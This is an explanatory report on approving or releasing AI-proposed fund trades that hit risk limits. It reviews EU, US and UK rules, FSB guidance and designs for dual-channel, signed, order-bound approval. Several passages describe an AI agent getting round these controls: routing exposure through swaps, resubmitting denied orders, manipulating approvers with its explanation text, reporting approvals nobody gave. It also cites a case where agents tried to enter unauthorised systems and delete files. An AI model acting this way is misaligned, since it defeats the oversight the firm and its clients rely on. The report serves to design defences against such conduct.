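| The manager sends orders directly to an exchange through a broker's systems | The broker, which bears sole responsibility if its client is not an investment firm |
| The manager is a member of the exchange and trades algorithmically | The manager |
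| The manager delegates trading to an investment firm that uses algorithms | That investment firm |

A broker that provides direct market access must keep exclusive authority over its own checks. The broker can therefore still stop an order after a fund has released its own block, and the fund can only ask the broker to let the order through.

ESMA encourages investment firms to assess themselves against Article 15 even if they don't trade algorithmically, and regards compliance as best practice. A fund manager not subject to the rules can sensibly use Article 15(6) as a model, but it shouldn't describe doing so as a legal requirement.

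The EU directive on alternative investment fund managers, which covers hedge funds among others, requires managers to separate risk management from portfolio management, both functionally and hierarchically. Under Delegated Regulation 231/2013, the people who run the portfolios may not supervise the risk staff, and the risk staff's pay must not depend on how the portfolios perform. Directive 2010/43 sets a similar requirement for UCITS managers, with some allowance for small or simple firms.

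The rule on pay goes further than ESMA's test, which matters because an approver who shares in the profit from a trade has a reason to release it. But fund law mainly covers monitoring limits and reporting breaches. It has no detailed equivalent of the release procedure in Article 15(6), so most managers have to design their own.

### The American approach

US rules allow something similar through a temporary change to the limit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Under the rule, brokers with access to an exchange must keep the required risk controls under their direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions. The broker Matrix Executions explains in *SEC Rule 15c3-5* that hedge funds and mutual funds are the broker's customers under this rule. They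 therefore can't release a block the broker has imposed.

The broker itself has more freedom. According to Mondaq's *SEC Staff Issues First Set of FAQs on Rule 15c3-5*, a broker that has started rejecting a customer's orders because the customer reached a credit or capital threshold may consider raising that threshold, but must follow its supervisory procedures and document its reasons. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, recommends a process for requesting, approving and reviewing such increases, and for returning limits to their original values. FINRA also wants firms to check that any automated controls for reversing the increases do so in time.

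Suppose a client has used $49m of a $50m limit and wants to place an order for $8m. If the broker raises the limit to $60m, the order goes through and the client has used $57m. Until the limit returns to $50m, the client can place another $3m of orders that nobody has specifically approved. A European release would have covered only the $8m. The American method of raising the limit is simpler because the broker changes only one number, but somebody has to remember to change it back. Citigroup left its emergency 15% threshold in place for two years, which is a good argument for making the reversal automatic.

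A higher credit threshold doesn't make a prohibited order lawful. SEC staff list separate duties to stop orders that fail any regulatory requirement that must be met before entry, and orders in securities the customer may not trade.

The American rule relevant to a fund manager is usually Rule 206(4)-7, the compliance rule for registered investment advisers. An adviser must adopt and implement written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Investment Advisers Act, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer. The rule does not require pre-trade checks or a second approver. But because advisers must implement their policies as well as write them, an adviser that ignores its own written release procedure may be in breach.

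### The AI Act and the British rules

The EU's AI Act adds little here. When ESMA published its briefing in February 2026, the Act's list of high-risk uses did not include AI-based algorithmic trading, though the list is reviewed annually. The Act's human oversight requirements for high-risk systems therefore don't apply to a model merely because it trades. Transparency duties may apply to a system intended to interact directly with people, which could include an assistant that explains trades to clients.

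RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but it requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable, and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. If nobody can explain why the model tried to buy another €6m of the shares, risk staff deciding whether to release the order can confirm the size of the excess but can't judge whether the reason for it is exceptional.

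Britain kept RTS 6, including Article 15(6), after leaving the EU. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys says the British version sets detailed requirements for firms that trade algorithmically. The FCA's *Regulatory Initiatives Grid* (May 2026) lists no plan to replace the standard among its wholesale markets initiatives. ESMA's briefing has no authority in Britain, so firms there follow the release procedure without being subject to ESMA's stricter guidance on overriding hard blocks.

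### What the FCA has found

The FCA's 2025 review of ten trading firms found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them, but weaker human oversight at some. Some compliance staff had little oversight of the controls and poorly understood how they worked, and some lacked the technical knowledge to challenge trading behaviour. Some firms' inventories of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them. At stronger firms, compliance staff questioned developers closely before an algorithm went live, and some firms required a senior manager to approve every change, however small.

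The FCA did not report how often these firms released blocked orders or who approved them, so the review can't show whether Article 15(6) works in practice. The ten firms were also principal traders, which trade with their own money and have no fund clients to protect.

The FCA's earlier work did include investment managers. Professional Adviser's *FCA flags algorithmic trading concerns* reported in 2018 that some of the firms reviewed lacked a suitable process for identifying their algorithmic trading. A firm without such a process can't tell which of its orders need the Article 15(6) procedure.

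The FCA listed trading controls at banks as a key area in its November update to *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026). Jakubowski (2026) reported in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* that the regulator had identified failures leading to undetected monitoring gaps and unintended trading positions. The FCA also plans to keep monitoring algorithms as firms rely more on automated execution and investment decisions, according to its *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026). It expects fund managers to have clear accountability, risk management and oversight for AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA regulatory priorities report 2026 wholesale markets and wholesale buy-side* (2026).

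A named approver makes accountability clear but doesn't guarantee a good decision. Article 15(6) doesn't specify what the approver must examine. A head of risk could verify the €6m purchase and then authorise it, relying both times on a position file and an explanation supplied by the system that proposed the trade. The firm would know whom to hold responsible, but a mistake in the file would still go undetected.

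## The view that two separate channels must agree

Article 15(6) allows the people who verify and authorise a release to rely on figures from the system that proposed the trade. A stricter design requires two channels to agree. The first channel consists of the model, its operator and the systems that normally propose and execute the fund's trades. The second leads to a different approver with a separate set of credentials, view of the facts and reporting line. The first channel can request a release but cannot complete one.

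### What one approver leaves exposed

An approver may be mistaken about the facts. Suppose the position file shows that the example fund holds €18m of the company's shares, but a purchase an hour ago raised the holding to €20m. The €6m order would bring it to €26m, or 6.5% of the fund. An approver who thinks they are allowing 6.0% will approve the order in good faith. Asking them to confirm won't help, because they will look at the same file again.

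An approver may also give in to pressure. A portfolio manager about to lose a good price may call every few minutes, or appeal to someone senior to both of them. An approver whose pay and promotion don't depend on the trading desk is harder to pressure.

Someone may also impersonate the approver. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) gives an example from payments, in which a fraudster uses a hijacked email account to get a payee's bank details changed. Access controls miss this because they test only whether a user may work in the system, and the user has logged in correctly. A fund that accepts approvals by email or chat has the same weakness. If the model handles those messages, it could also report an approval that nobody gave.

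When two channels must agree, an error or an attack has to get past both. This protects the fund only if the channels fail for different reasons, and it is easy to build two that share a weakness.

### Three meanings of "dual-channel"

The term has no settled meaning, and people use it for arrangements that protect against different things.

The two channels can be two people, as in maker-checker. The portfolio manager asks for the blocked decision to be released and a risk officer approves the request, perhaps on the same screen and from the same figures.

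"Two separate channels" can also mean two communication routes, and one person may use both. The request arrives through the trading system, but the approver answers on a separate device, much as a bank customer confirms an online payment on a phone.

The two channels can also be two independent systems. A program outside the trading desk's control takes the fund's holdings from the custodian, the bank that keeps its securities, and calculates the 6.0% figure itself. If its result differs from the first system's, the order waits until someone finds out why.

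| Arrangement | Wrong position file | Pressure from the desk | Hijacked account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people using one system | Little protection | Helps if the second person reports elsewhere | Attacker needs both accounts |
| One person using two routes | No protection | No protection | Attacker needs both routes |
| One person comparing two systems | Helps if the systems have different sources | No protection | Little protection |

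A fund that wants protection against all three problems has to combine the arrangements. A vendor offering "dual-channel approval" may be selling only one of them, so a buyer should ask which one.

### From a blocked order to a release

Most of the parts for a full design come from 2026 proposals for controlling AI agents. Schrock specifies a signed record of a person's approval. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a checkpoint that every action must pass before it takes effect. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) covers companies that let agents act on their internal systems. None of them deals with investment funds, so the table shows their ideas adapted to funds.

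| State | Who can move the order on | On failure or silence |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The first channel, by submitting the order | Nothing reaches the market |
| Checked | The pre-trade check, which passes, holds or denies the order | The order stops |
| Held | The release system, which the risk function controls | The order closes at its deadline |
| Sent to the second channel | The approver whom the fund's policy names | A deputy gets the request, with the same deadline |
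| Answered or expired | The approver, by approving or denying | Silence counts as refusal |
| Re-checked | The pre-trade check, using current data | The order closes, and the first channel may propose a new one |
| Executed once or closed | The execution system, which uses up the approval | Staff ask the broker what happened before anyone resends the order |

The check has to decide whether a blocked order may wait for a person. Fatmi's checkpoint permits, defers or denies each action. A denial is final, and only a deferred action can wait. A fund can do the same if it records where each limit comes from. The check denies the €6m purchase if it would break the law or the client's mandate, but can hold it if it would break only the firm's own 5% limit.

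While the order is held, the first channel may withdraw it but may not edit it or choose who decides. Schrock requires the verifying system to refuse a request if its approvers differ from those whom current policy selects, even if every signature is genuine. Without that rule, a portfolio manager could send each request to whichever approver refuses least often.

If silence counted as consent, an attacker would only need to keep the approver busy. In Schrock's example the request expires after fifteen minutes and nobody can revive it. Fatmi treats a failure to reach a decision as a denial. Tallam offers several ways to interrupt an agent, and they treat silence differently. Under "defer", a missed deadline leads to a fresh evaluation, which may send the question to someone more senior. Under "pause", the agent can resume when the timer runs out, so a fund shouldn't use a pause to wait for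 an approval. "Escalate" waits for an answer, but the answer may come from a more authorised AI agent, so a fund that wants a human decision has to specify one.

Schrock also has approvers sign their denials, and a denial closes the request permanently. But the model can propose the same purchase in a new request. The second approver therefore needs to see earlier denials, or the model can keep resubmitting the purchase until someone approves it.

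The last step can fail without anyone knowing. Suppose the execution system sends the order and the connection drops before the broker confirms it. Resending could buy the shares twice and take the holding to €30m, or 7.5% of the fund. Schrock requires implementers to test for such timeouts and show that their software does not proceed or retry blindly.

### Tying the approval to one order

Suppose the shares cost €50 each. The fund holds 360,000 of them, and the €6m order is for another 120,000. If the approver replies only "go ahead", someone could apply that reply to an order for 150,000 shares, or to a different company's shares.

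Schrock's solution is to have the approver sign a hash of the exact order. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a text. Changing 120,000 to 120,001 in the order produces a completely different hash. The software first puts the order into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed sequence, so that the same order always has the same hash.

The hash then goes into a longer statement that lists the proposer, the approver, the policy version that applies, the system that may rely on the approval, a one-time number and an expiry time. After the approver provides a fingerprint or PIN, their device signs the whole statement with a private key, a secret that never leaves the device. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but the company running the approval service can't forge it.

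Before the order goes out, the executing system recalculates the hash from the order it has received. It rejects the order if the result differs from the signed hash or if the risk function has changed the policy since the approver signed. An approved exception to a 5% limit would therefore lapse if the firm cut the limit to 4% before the order went out.

The one-time number separates orders that look the same. A fund might want to buy 120,000 shares on Monday and another 120,000 on Tuesday, and Monday's approval shouldn't cover Tuesday's order. The number has at least 128 random bits, so nobody can guess it, and the executing system marks it as used when the order goes through. Fatmi identifies a repeat by the hash of the action alone. With that method, the system would treat Tuesday's purchase as a duplicate unless the fund included a date or reference number in the order or wrote a rule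 to permit repeats.

When a request needs two approvals, someone could also combine approvals from two people who never agreed at the same time. For example, Anna might approve Monday's request but Ben lets it expire, and on Tuesday Ben might approve a new request for the same order while Anna is away. Schrock prevents this with a second random number that every approver on one request must sign. The executing side, or another party that it trusts, issues this number, because a proposer who chose it could reuse an old one.

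Schrock also bars whoever starts a request from approving it. When policy requires several approvers, they must all be different, and a partial set of approvals has no effect. Software enforces these rules by comparing identifiers, so it can't detect whether one person controls two of them.

### What the approver sees

A valid signature shows that a key holder approved a particular order, but not that they understood it. Schrock considers the most serious risk to be that an approver signs one action while the screen displays another. The signing software must therefore build its display from the same data that it hashes. For actions above a threshold set by the organisation, the main details must also be sent over a separate channel to a second display that the approval service does not control.

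For a fund, the second channel should display the order accurately and also calculate its value and the resulting holding from the channel's own prices and position data. An approver who sees only "Buy 120,000 shares" can't tell that the holding would reach 6.0%. An accurate copy of Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022 would have shown the 58 million units that the trader typed, but not that they were worth US$444bn.

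Schrock lets the proposing agent explain why it is asking for approval. The agent picks a category, such as the size of the action or its own uncertainty, and may add up to 280 characters of text. The approver signs this explanation along with the order. The July version of the draft warns that an attacker could use the text to manipulate the approver, so Schrock wants it labelled as an unverified claim and displayed without links or formatting. The fund's policy may not relax any requirement based on what the agent writes, since a model that could avoid a second approver this way would soon learn which wording works.

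Schrock's document is an individual internet draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The August 2026 version lists its intended status as "Standards Track", but the IETF's page for the version from a week earlier shows that no part of the organisation had adopted it. The August draft expires in February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

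The design has had some testing. Schrock reports computer-checked models in which an approval can't be replayed and nobody can approve their own request. These models assume that signatures work perfectly and leave out the approver's screen. The procedure for verifying approvals before execution has one reference program and 27 test cases, all from the same code repository. These results are reasonable evidence that the rules are logically sound, but weak evidence that a fund's installation would follow them.

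### Why approval alone doesn't send the order

In Fatmi's design, a person's approval changes the recorded state of the system, and the checkpoint then evaluates the action again under the current policy. The order goes ahead only if this second evaluation returns "permit", whereas in many approval systems clicking "approve" starts the transaction. Schrock similarly treats the signed approval as evidence that another system must assess before it authorises anything.

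The separation matters because the facts can change while the order waits. For example, the approver might allow a one-off holding of up to 6.0%, and the share price might then rise by 3% before the release.

| | At approval | At the re-check |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | €50.00 | €51.50 |
| Existing 360,000 shares | €18.00m | €18.54m |
| Another 120,000 shares | €6.00m | €6.18m |
| Holding after purchase | €24.00m | €24.72m |
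| Value of the fund | €400.00m | €400.54m |
| Holding as a share of the fund | 6.00% | 6.17% |

The fund's value rises by only €0.54m, because it doesn't yet own the extra shares. The order is still for 120,000 shares, so its hash hasn't changed and the approver's signature is still valid. But the purchase would take the holding above the 6.0% that the approver allowed, so the re-check rejects it.

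A maximum price on the order could have stopped this purchase too, but it wouldn't catch every change. If clients withdrew €10m while the price stayed at €50, the same purchase would bring the holding to €24m of €390m, or 6.15%. The re-check would catch this because it recalculates the holding from current data. The re-check should still apply the fund's other limits in full, since the approver agreed to exceed only this one.

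After the 3% rise, the fund could buy 106,648 shares for about €5.49m and stay within 6.0%. The software shouldn't reduce the order on its own, because the smaller order has a different hash, which the approver hasn't signed. The first channel can submit the smaller order for a new approval, though the price may have moved again by then.

The approver could avoid some of these refusals by leaving a margin. The original order would have taken the holding to exactly 6.0%, so any rise in the share price would have blocked it. A ceiling of 6.2% would have allowed for a rise of about 3.5%. The approver has to choose the margin when signing, while they can weigh the extra risk. If the execution system added a tolerance afterwards, the first channel would in effect be raising the approved ceiling.

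The re-check can also pass an order that nobody should want any more. If the share price fell by 10%, the completed holding would be €21.6m of €398.2m, or 5.4%. This is well below the ceiling, so the order would pass even if the price had fallen because of news that removed the reason for buying. An approver worried about this can set a minimum price as well as a maximum holding, and the order will lapse if the price drops below that minimum.

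The execution program may fill a large order in small pieces over an afternoon, so a single re-check at the start is a poor guide to the price at four o'clock. The fund can treat the approval as an allowance of 120,000 shares, deduct each piece from it and check the 6.0% ceiling each time. It also needs to reserve room for an order as soon as the re-check passes. Otherwise two approved orders could pass at the same moment because neither check counted the other order.

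### Ways around the second channel

An approval tied to one exact order doesn't stop the model from reaching the same result by other means. If the check blocks a purchase of shares, the model might propose a swap, a contract that pays the fund the return on those shares. A rule that covers only share purchases wouldn't block the swap.

Tallam handles this by basing the approval requirement on what an action achieves. In one of the paper's examples, an agent needs permission to send a message outside the company, so it instead adds an outsider to a meeting, and the invitation contains the details. Both actions send information outside, so both require approval. A fund could likewise require approval for anything that raises its exposure to a company above 5%, whether through shares, options or swaps. The check would need data on how much exposure each contract creates.

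Tallam applies the same approach to a bank's customer-service agent. The bank can't quietly reverse a payment once it has gone out, so the system must escalate every transfer before it commits. Tallam compares this to maker-checker. A share purchase is easier to undo than a payment, but selling the shares again costs money and may move the price. It therefore makes sense to re-check the order before it leaves rather than rely on correcting mistakes later.

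The model also must not hold credentials that the broker will accept, or it could send the order directly, without approval. Fatmi suggests issuing execution credentials only after the checkpoint permits an action, and limiting them to that action. Schrock distinguishes systems by where they enforce approval. Protection is strongest if the system that carries out the action verifies the approval itself. If separate software in between does the check, an operator who controls its code can bypass it. Some systems only record approvals and don't enforce them. At a fund, the strongest protection would mean verifying approvals in the gateway that connects to the broker.

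Fatmi tested a prototype on one desktop computer. It received a million duplicate requests from 64 parallel processes and never executed an action twice. In another test, 500 processes waited for a person's decision on one action, and all received the same answer. Attempts to bypass the checkpoint, for example by calling a tool directly, all failed. Fatmi also reports that 0.07% of execution attempts in normal operation went ahead without a valid permit, and attributes them to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests. This seems inconsistent with a checkpoint that nothing can bypass, and the paper doesn't fully explain it.

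These results also come from a single program with one record of used approvals, but a fund may have several servers and brokers. Schrock guarantees one-time use only among systems that share a record. If two gateways keep separate records, each could accept the same approval once, and the fund would buy 240,000 shares.

Tallam offers less test evidence. The core of the policy engine reached decisions in a few millionths of a second, but the whole system has not yet been tested with working agents. When part of the system can't carry out its share of a decision, Tallam's design stops the action by default. That is the right default for a blocked purchase, and all three designs share it.

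### KYE Protocol's version

The phrase "refused and routed dual-channel" comes from KYE Protocol's *KYE Investment Decision Authority Pack for AI-assisted investment decisions & committee approvals*, a product page for investment firms. The pack has four steps. An AI agent proposes a decision. Software then checks it against the mandate and confirms that a named person or committee has authority over it. The decision remains advisory until that person or committee signs off, and the system then seals a signed record of the model, data, checks and outcome.

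KYE Protocol treats an investment committee's approval of a decision as irreversible and requires two people to sign off on it: the portfolio manager who recommended the investment, and either a committee member or the chief investment officer. The portfolio manager is approving their own recommendation, so only the second person is outside the first channel. This is a form of maker-checker, and its value depends on how independent the second person is.

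The pack doesn't define "dual-channel", but uses it for decisions that nobody has reviewed or in which the system has low confidence. For decisions that breach a limit, KYE Protocol says only that the software refuses them. On a literal reading, the €6m purchase would stop there, and the second channel would handle a different group of decisions.

KYE Protocol's *Every consequential AI-agent action passes through one of these* describes the company's approval modes. Some actions need no approval. Medium-risk actions need one approver by default, high-risk actions need two, and critical actions involving regulated data need two plus legal review. A firm can also delegate approval to another role. KYE Protocol reserves an automatic mode but forbids it for high-risk actions. A fund using this scheme would have to decide how risky a breach of its own limit is, because one person could approve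 a breach rated medium-risk.

Reviewers can approve, reject, edit or escalate a proposed action. Requests wait in a queue that highlights overdue cases and those needing a second approval, and the system can route them to risk, compliance or legal staff. If an approver edits an order, for example by reducing it from 120,000 shares to 100,000, any earlier approval applied to a different order, and the fund should ask for it again.

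KYE Protocol also describes an emergency route called break-glass. If an agent or a person tries to grant themselves authority or change their own authority, the software rejects the request, and no ordinary approval can reverse the rejection. The operator has to use the emergency route, which has a separate audit. KYE Protocol doesn't offer this route for releasing orders that exceed an investment limit.

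The order in which the software applies its rules adds to the uncertainty. In KYE Protocol's *KYE Rules Gateway*, a denial outranks every other result, and a requirement for human approval comes second. Suppose one rule denies any purchase that takes a holding above 5%, and another sends large purchases to a person. The €6m order triggers both, so the software denies it without sending it to the approver. If someone approves the order anyway and the model resubmits it, the first rule will deny it again.

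A firm could avoid this by having the rule require approval for purchases above 5% instead of denying them. Or the rule could deny them unless a valid approval exists. KYE Protocol's rule language appears able to express that, because it can test whether a piece of information exists and combine tests with "not". The denial would then stop applying once the second channel had approved the purchase, much like Fatmi's second evaluation. But KYE Protocol doesn't say that its product works this way, and its published materials don't make clear how a refused decision later becomes an approved one.

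Outsiders can't settle the question by examining the design. *Agentic Governance with Authority Finality*, KYE Protocol's white paper, lists approval and denial as separate outcomes but describes the software's method of evaluating decisions as proprietary. The company's investment pack names no customers, and its commercial terms are available only under a non-disclosure agreement. KYE Protocol reports that the rules gateway passed 12 unit tests, which are small automated tests of individual functions. Those results aren't evidence that a fund has used the system to handle blocked trades, or that it worked.

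### What a second channel costs

Requiring agreement blocks more good trades as well as more bad ones. Suppose a portfolio manager and a risk officer each wrongly approve one bad order in ten and wrongly refuse one good order in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both must agree, only 1% of bad orders get through, but the fund loses 19% of the good ones. If both people rely on the same faulty file, the fund still pays for two reviews, but far more than 1% of the bad orders will pass.

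Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the order. A second channel makes sense for the €6m purchase, because the purchase would exceed the limit by €4m and losing the trade would cost the fund little. It makes less sense for an order blocked only by stale data, because the remedy is to correct the data, not to release the order.

The volume of requests also matters. Tallam expects most automatic checks to finish within a fraction of a second, though detailed checks on data may take seconds. A person may need several minutes to examine a request properly, and longer if they have to find the derivative contract or call the client. In the July version of the draft, Schrock limits signed approval to rare, high-risk actions and leaves routine actions to automatic rules. A fund whose limits block dozens of purchases a day should fix the cause before it hires more approvers.

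The design also needs people who are available. If an approver answers within fifteen minutes nine times out of ten, adding an equally reliable deputy raises the chance of an answer to 99%, provided they aren't away for the same reason. But people often are away for the same reason. Citigroup's mistaken sale happened on a British public holiday, when the team that normally monitored such orders was on leave.

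Requiring both channels to agree does the most harm when the blocked order would protect the fund. An exemption for trades that reduce risk covers simple sales, but not the hedge that would take the fund €0.5m over its limit on exposure to a bank. If the approver and the deputy are both unreachable, that order expires after fifteen minutes while the shares continue to fall. The firm could give the second channel a third approver in another time zone, or arrange emergency access for such hedges, with a fixed maximum size and a review the next morning. It shouldn't let the portfolio manager approve the hedge alone, because the desk would then have a reason to describe many situations as emergencies.

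## The view that people should set the bounds and software should decide

Even a full-time approver can examine only a limited number of orders a day. Some conclude from this that people shouldn't approve individual orders. They would have people set the limits, watch the results and step in rarely, while software handles each blocked order.

Supporters of this view agree with the strict view that people shouldn't release orders one at a time, but they want software to do more with a blocked order than refuse it. It could reduce the order to what the limit allows, or send it to a second model for review. It could also keep trading within the limits until losses reach a level at which a person takes over. Software can't release an order above a hard block at a firm covered by Article 15(6), because a designated individual must authorise the release.

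### How much work approval creates

A careful review might take six minutes, enough time to open the position file, recalculate the holding and read the reason for the trade. At that rate, 40 blocked orders a day take one approver four hours, and 400 take 40 hours. To review 400, the fund would need five people working on nothing else for a full eight-hour day, or ten if two people must review every order. One person reviewing all 400 in eight hours would have 72 seconds for each.

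Blocked orders also tend to arrive together. If 20 come in at once after a piece of news and each request expires after 15 minutes, one approver can either review two properly and let the other 18 lapse, or spend 45 seconds on each of the 20.

The daily review workload is the number of proposed orders, multiplied by the share that exceed a limit, multiplied by the time each review takes. If a large fund's model proposes 8,000 orders a day, most of them small, the firm's choice of limits largely determines how many need a second person's approval.

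| Limit on one order | Orders above it each day | Review time at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| €250,000 | 400 | 40 hours |
| €1m | 40 | 4 hours |
| €4m | 4 | 24 minutes |

Raising the limit from €250,000 to €1m removes nine-tenths of the approvers' work, but it lets 360 more orders a day reach the market unreviewed. A firm short of approvers will be tempted to raise the limit just to reduce their workload, even though the risk hasn't changed.

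Building the limits into the model can often reduce the number of approval requests without loosening any limit. A model that targets holdings of 6% when the limit is 5% will keep producing blocked orders. If it instead treats 5% as a constraint when it builds the portfolio, it will rarely propose an order that breaks the limit. The pre-trade check then mostly catches faults, so a sudden rise in blocked orders is a sign that something has broken.

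### What the Financial Stability Board recommends

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes several forms of human oversight in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation report published in June 2026. With a "human in the loop", a person approves every decision, which may suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. A "human on the loop" intervenes periodically or when necessary, for example when the software has low confidence in its output. A "human in command" decides how much autonomy the software has and sets its guardrails. The FSB intends this last form for highly autonomous systems, and it is the closest match to a fund where people set the bounds and software decides.

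The FSB's June report still suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value for AI agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' money. It also suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems and keeping an audit trail of their transactions. The report doesn't specify the value, so each firm has to choose one, and that choice determines the workload just as an order limit does. Because approval depends on a transaction's size rather than on whether it breaks a limit, a €6m purchase within every limit could need two approvals, while a small order that breaks one could need none.

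The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* says the FSB's recommendations on oversight stem from the limits of human review at scale. The June report accepts that AI may have to do some of the monitoring, but leaves firms and individuals accountable for the outcome. It also advises firms to investigate people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version, published on 15 October, contains 12 voluntary practices. One is human oversight in proportion to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each use. The FSB added material on AI agents after the consultation.

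Some technology companies criticised case-by-case approval more directly. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* argues that people are effective at designing rules and handling cases referred to them, but not at reviewing outputs in real time. It cites an FSB case study in which an AI agent proposes rules for detecting fraud and a bank's analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. One approval therefore covers every payment to which the rule applies. GOLDAi's founder, Malka Sprung, discloses a commercial interest and a pending patent. The working paper attached to the response describes a prototype but doesn't compare its results with those of other designs.

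Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation* warns that human oversight can become routine approval while still existing on paper. But it supports dual authorisation for financial transactions, and recommends basing the requirement on what a system has authority to do. Otherwise, a firm could avoid the control by calling a system that places trades a "copilot". Neither response measures how often human reviewers miss bad decisions, so both are more useful for explaining how approval could fail than for showing that it does.

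### Governing software with a written policy

*The Self-Driving Portfolio* gives a detailed example of this approach in investment. Ang and colleagues argue that human attention is the scarcest resource at a large investor. They estimate that a chief investment officer can oversee perhaps 10 to 15 departments, and that an investment committee meets only monthly or quarterly. In their system, people write the investment policy statement and AI agents carry out every later stage of the analysis.

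Twenty-one of the agents each build a portfolio using a different method. The agent acting as chief risk officer doesn't vote, but writes a standard report on each portfolio, covering its volatility, past falls in value, concentration and compliance with the policy statement. The other agents review and rank each other's portfolios, and an agent acting as chief investment officer combines them into one recommendation. The committee receives a memo that flags any missed targets, so people examine one recommendation instead of 21.

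People adjust the system's freedom by editing the policy statement. For more control, they can tighten the cap on tracking error or set a minimum holding for an asset class. A separate agent compares past forecasts with actual returns and rewrites the other agents' code and instructions. It can't edit the policy statement or the files that enforce it, and a person must approve any change above a set threshold of importance. Many small changes could still add up to a large one, so a fund that copies this design should apply the threshold to the total change since a person last reviewed the system.

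The March 2026 run was a single illustration, and Ang and colleagues don't present it as evidence of better returns. They also warn that a committee could approve the memo without scrutinising it, and suggest requiring the committee to record its response to each flagged deviation. Asking people for fewer decisions gives them more time for each one, but doesn't ensure that they use it.

The policy also has to be enforceable. DIGIT describes a case study from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer tested AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. Prompt instructions are therefore not enough, and the limits need to be in software the agents can't change.

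People may also leave something out of the policy. Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, simulated eight decisions based on four invented client mandates. The software ruled out any option that broke a stated requirement, then chose the best of the rest. It correctly optimised what it was given each time, but when the researchers left out the client's future liabilities, two of its choices left the client short of cash. When they left out the manager's terms, two choices exceeded the manager's capacity. Misstating the balance between the client's interests and the manager's changed four more.

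A missing limit is as dangerous in the dual-channel design as in one where people set the limits and software decides. A person might notice a risk that nobody wrote down, but the second approver sees only the orders that the check has blocked, and the check never blocks an order that breaks no written limit.

Checking a sample of the orders that passed would help with both. Reviewing 40 random orders from the 8,000 that the larger fund's model proposes each day would take four hours, the same as reviewing 40 blocked orders. If a fault affects 1% of orders and the reviewer would recognise it, the reviewer has a 33% chance of finding it on the first day and an 87% chance within five days. The sample would probably miss a single bad order, which has only a 0.5% chance of being included.

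### Cutting an order to fit the limit

The simplest way for software to handle a blocked order is to shrink it. If the fund already holds *x*, the limit is *L* and the model orders *q*, the software buys the smaller of *q* and *L − x*. If there is no room left, it buys nothing. The example fund has €2m of room, so the €6m order for 120,000 shares becomes a €2m order for 40,000. If several limits apply, the software uses the one that leaves the least room.

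Nobody has to approve the reduced order, because it stays within the limit. The dual-channel design rules out reducing an order after approval because that would invalidate the signature, but this order has no signature.

Automatic reduction can also help in an emergency. In the earlier bank-limit example, the fund had only €0.5m of room for its €1m options hedge. Software could buy half the options immediately instead of letting the whole order expire while the approvers were away.

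Software that reduces orders to fit a limit can turn a mistaken order into a smaller mistaken order. If software had cut Citigroup's mistaken basket to fit the US$4bn limit that the bank later introduced, it would still have tried to sell US$4bn of shares instead of the intended US$58m. Blocking the basket would have prevented any sale. Software should therefore reduce an order only when it is normal in every respect except the position it would create, and refuse the order if it also breaks a limit on price or order size.

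The software should reduce linked orders together. Suppose the model wants to buy €6m of one company's shares and sell short €6m of a competitor's, so that a general fall in the market would have little effect on the pair. If the software cuts only the purchase to €2m, the fund has a €4m net bet against the market that the model never proposed. The software should cut both orders to €2m or refuse both.

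A firm can also leave a margin for price rises by cutting orders to 4.8% of the fund instead of 5%. The example fund would then buy €1.2m of the shares.

### Returning control to a person after losses

A loss threshold lets software trade without approval until the fund has lost a set amount, and then a person takes over. The FSB's June report includes such triggers, based on performance measures. It also describes "kill switches" that range from a complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation. A fund might restrict its software to reducing positions after a 1% loss in one day, and stop it entirely after 1.5%.

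The threshold determines how often people have to step in. Suppose the example fund's daily returns average about zero and have a standard deviation, a measure of their usual spread, of 0.5%. If the returns follow a normal distribution, the fund will lose more than 1%, or €4m, on about six trading days a year. It will lose more than 1.5%, or €6m, about once in three years. Real markets produce extreme days more often than a normal distribution predicts, so losses would exceed both thresholds more often.

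That is a much lighter load than 40 requests a day, but the person is called only after the fund has lost money. A loss threshold is a poor substitute for a limit on concentration. If the fund somehow built up a €24m holding and the rest of the portfolio stayed flat, the shares would have to fall by about 17% in a day before the loss reached €4m. The holding could stay above the concentration limit for a year without triggering a call. The trigger also gives little protection if the model supplies the prices or positions used to calculate the loss.

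Whoever takes over may be badly prepared. Ang and colleagues cite research on "automation surprise", in which people who monitor an automated system lose track of what it is doing. A portfolio manager who hasn't examined the strategy for months would have to understand it during a bad day. The firm can help by rehearsing the handover and deciding in advance what happens first, such as stopping new purchases while the manager reads the positions. Certavixx considers an untested emergency stop a weakness that good controls elsewhere can't make up for.

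### A second model as reviewer

A fund could have a second AI model review blocked orders, since software can check 400 a day without the fatigue a human reviewer would face. But a model given the same information as the first is likely to repeat its mistake. If the position file is wrong or the price history omits a share split, both models will reach the wrong answer for the same reason.

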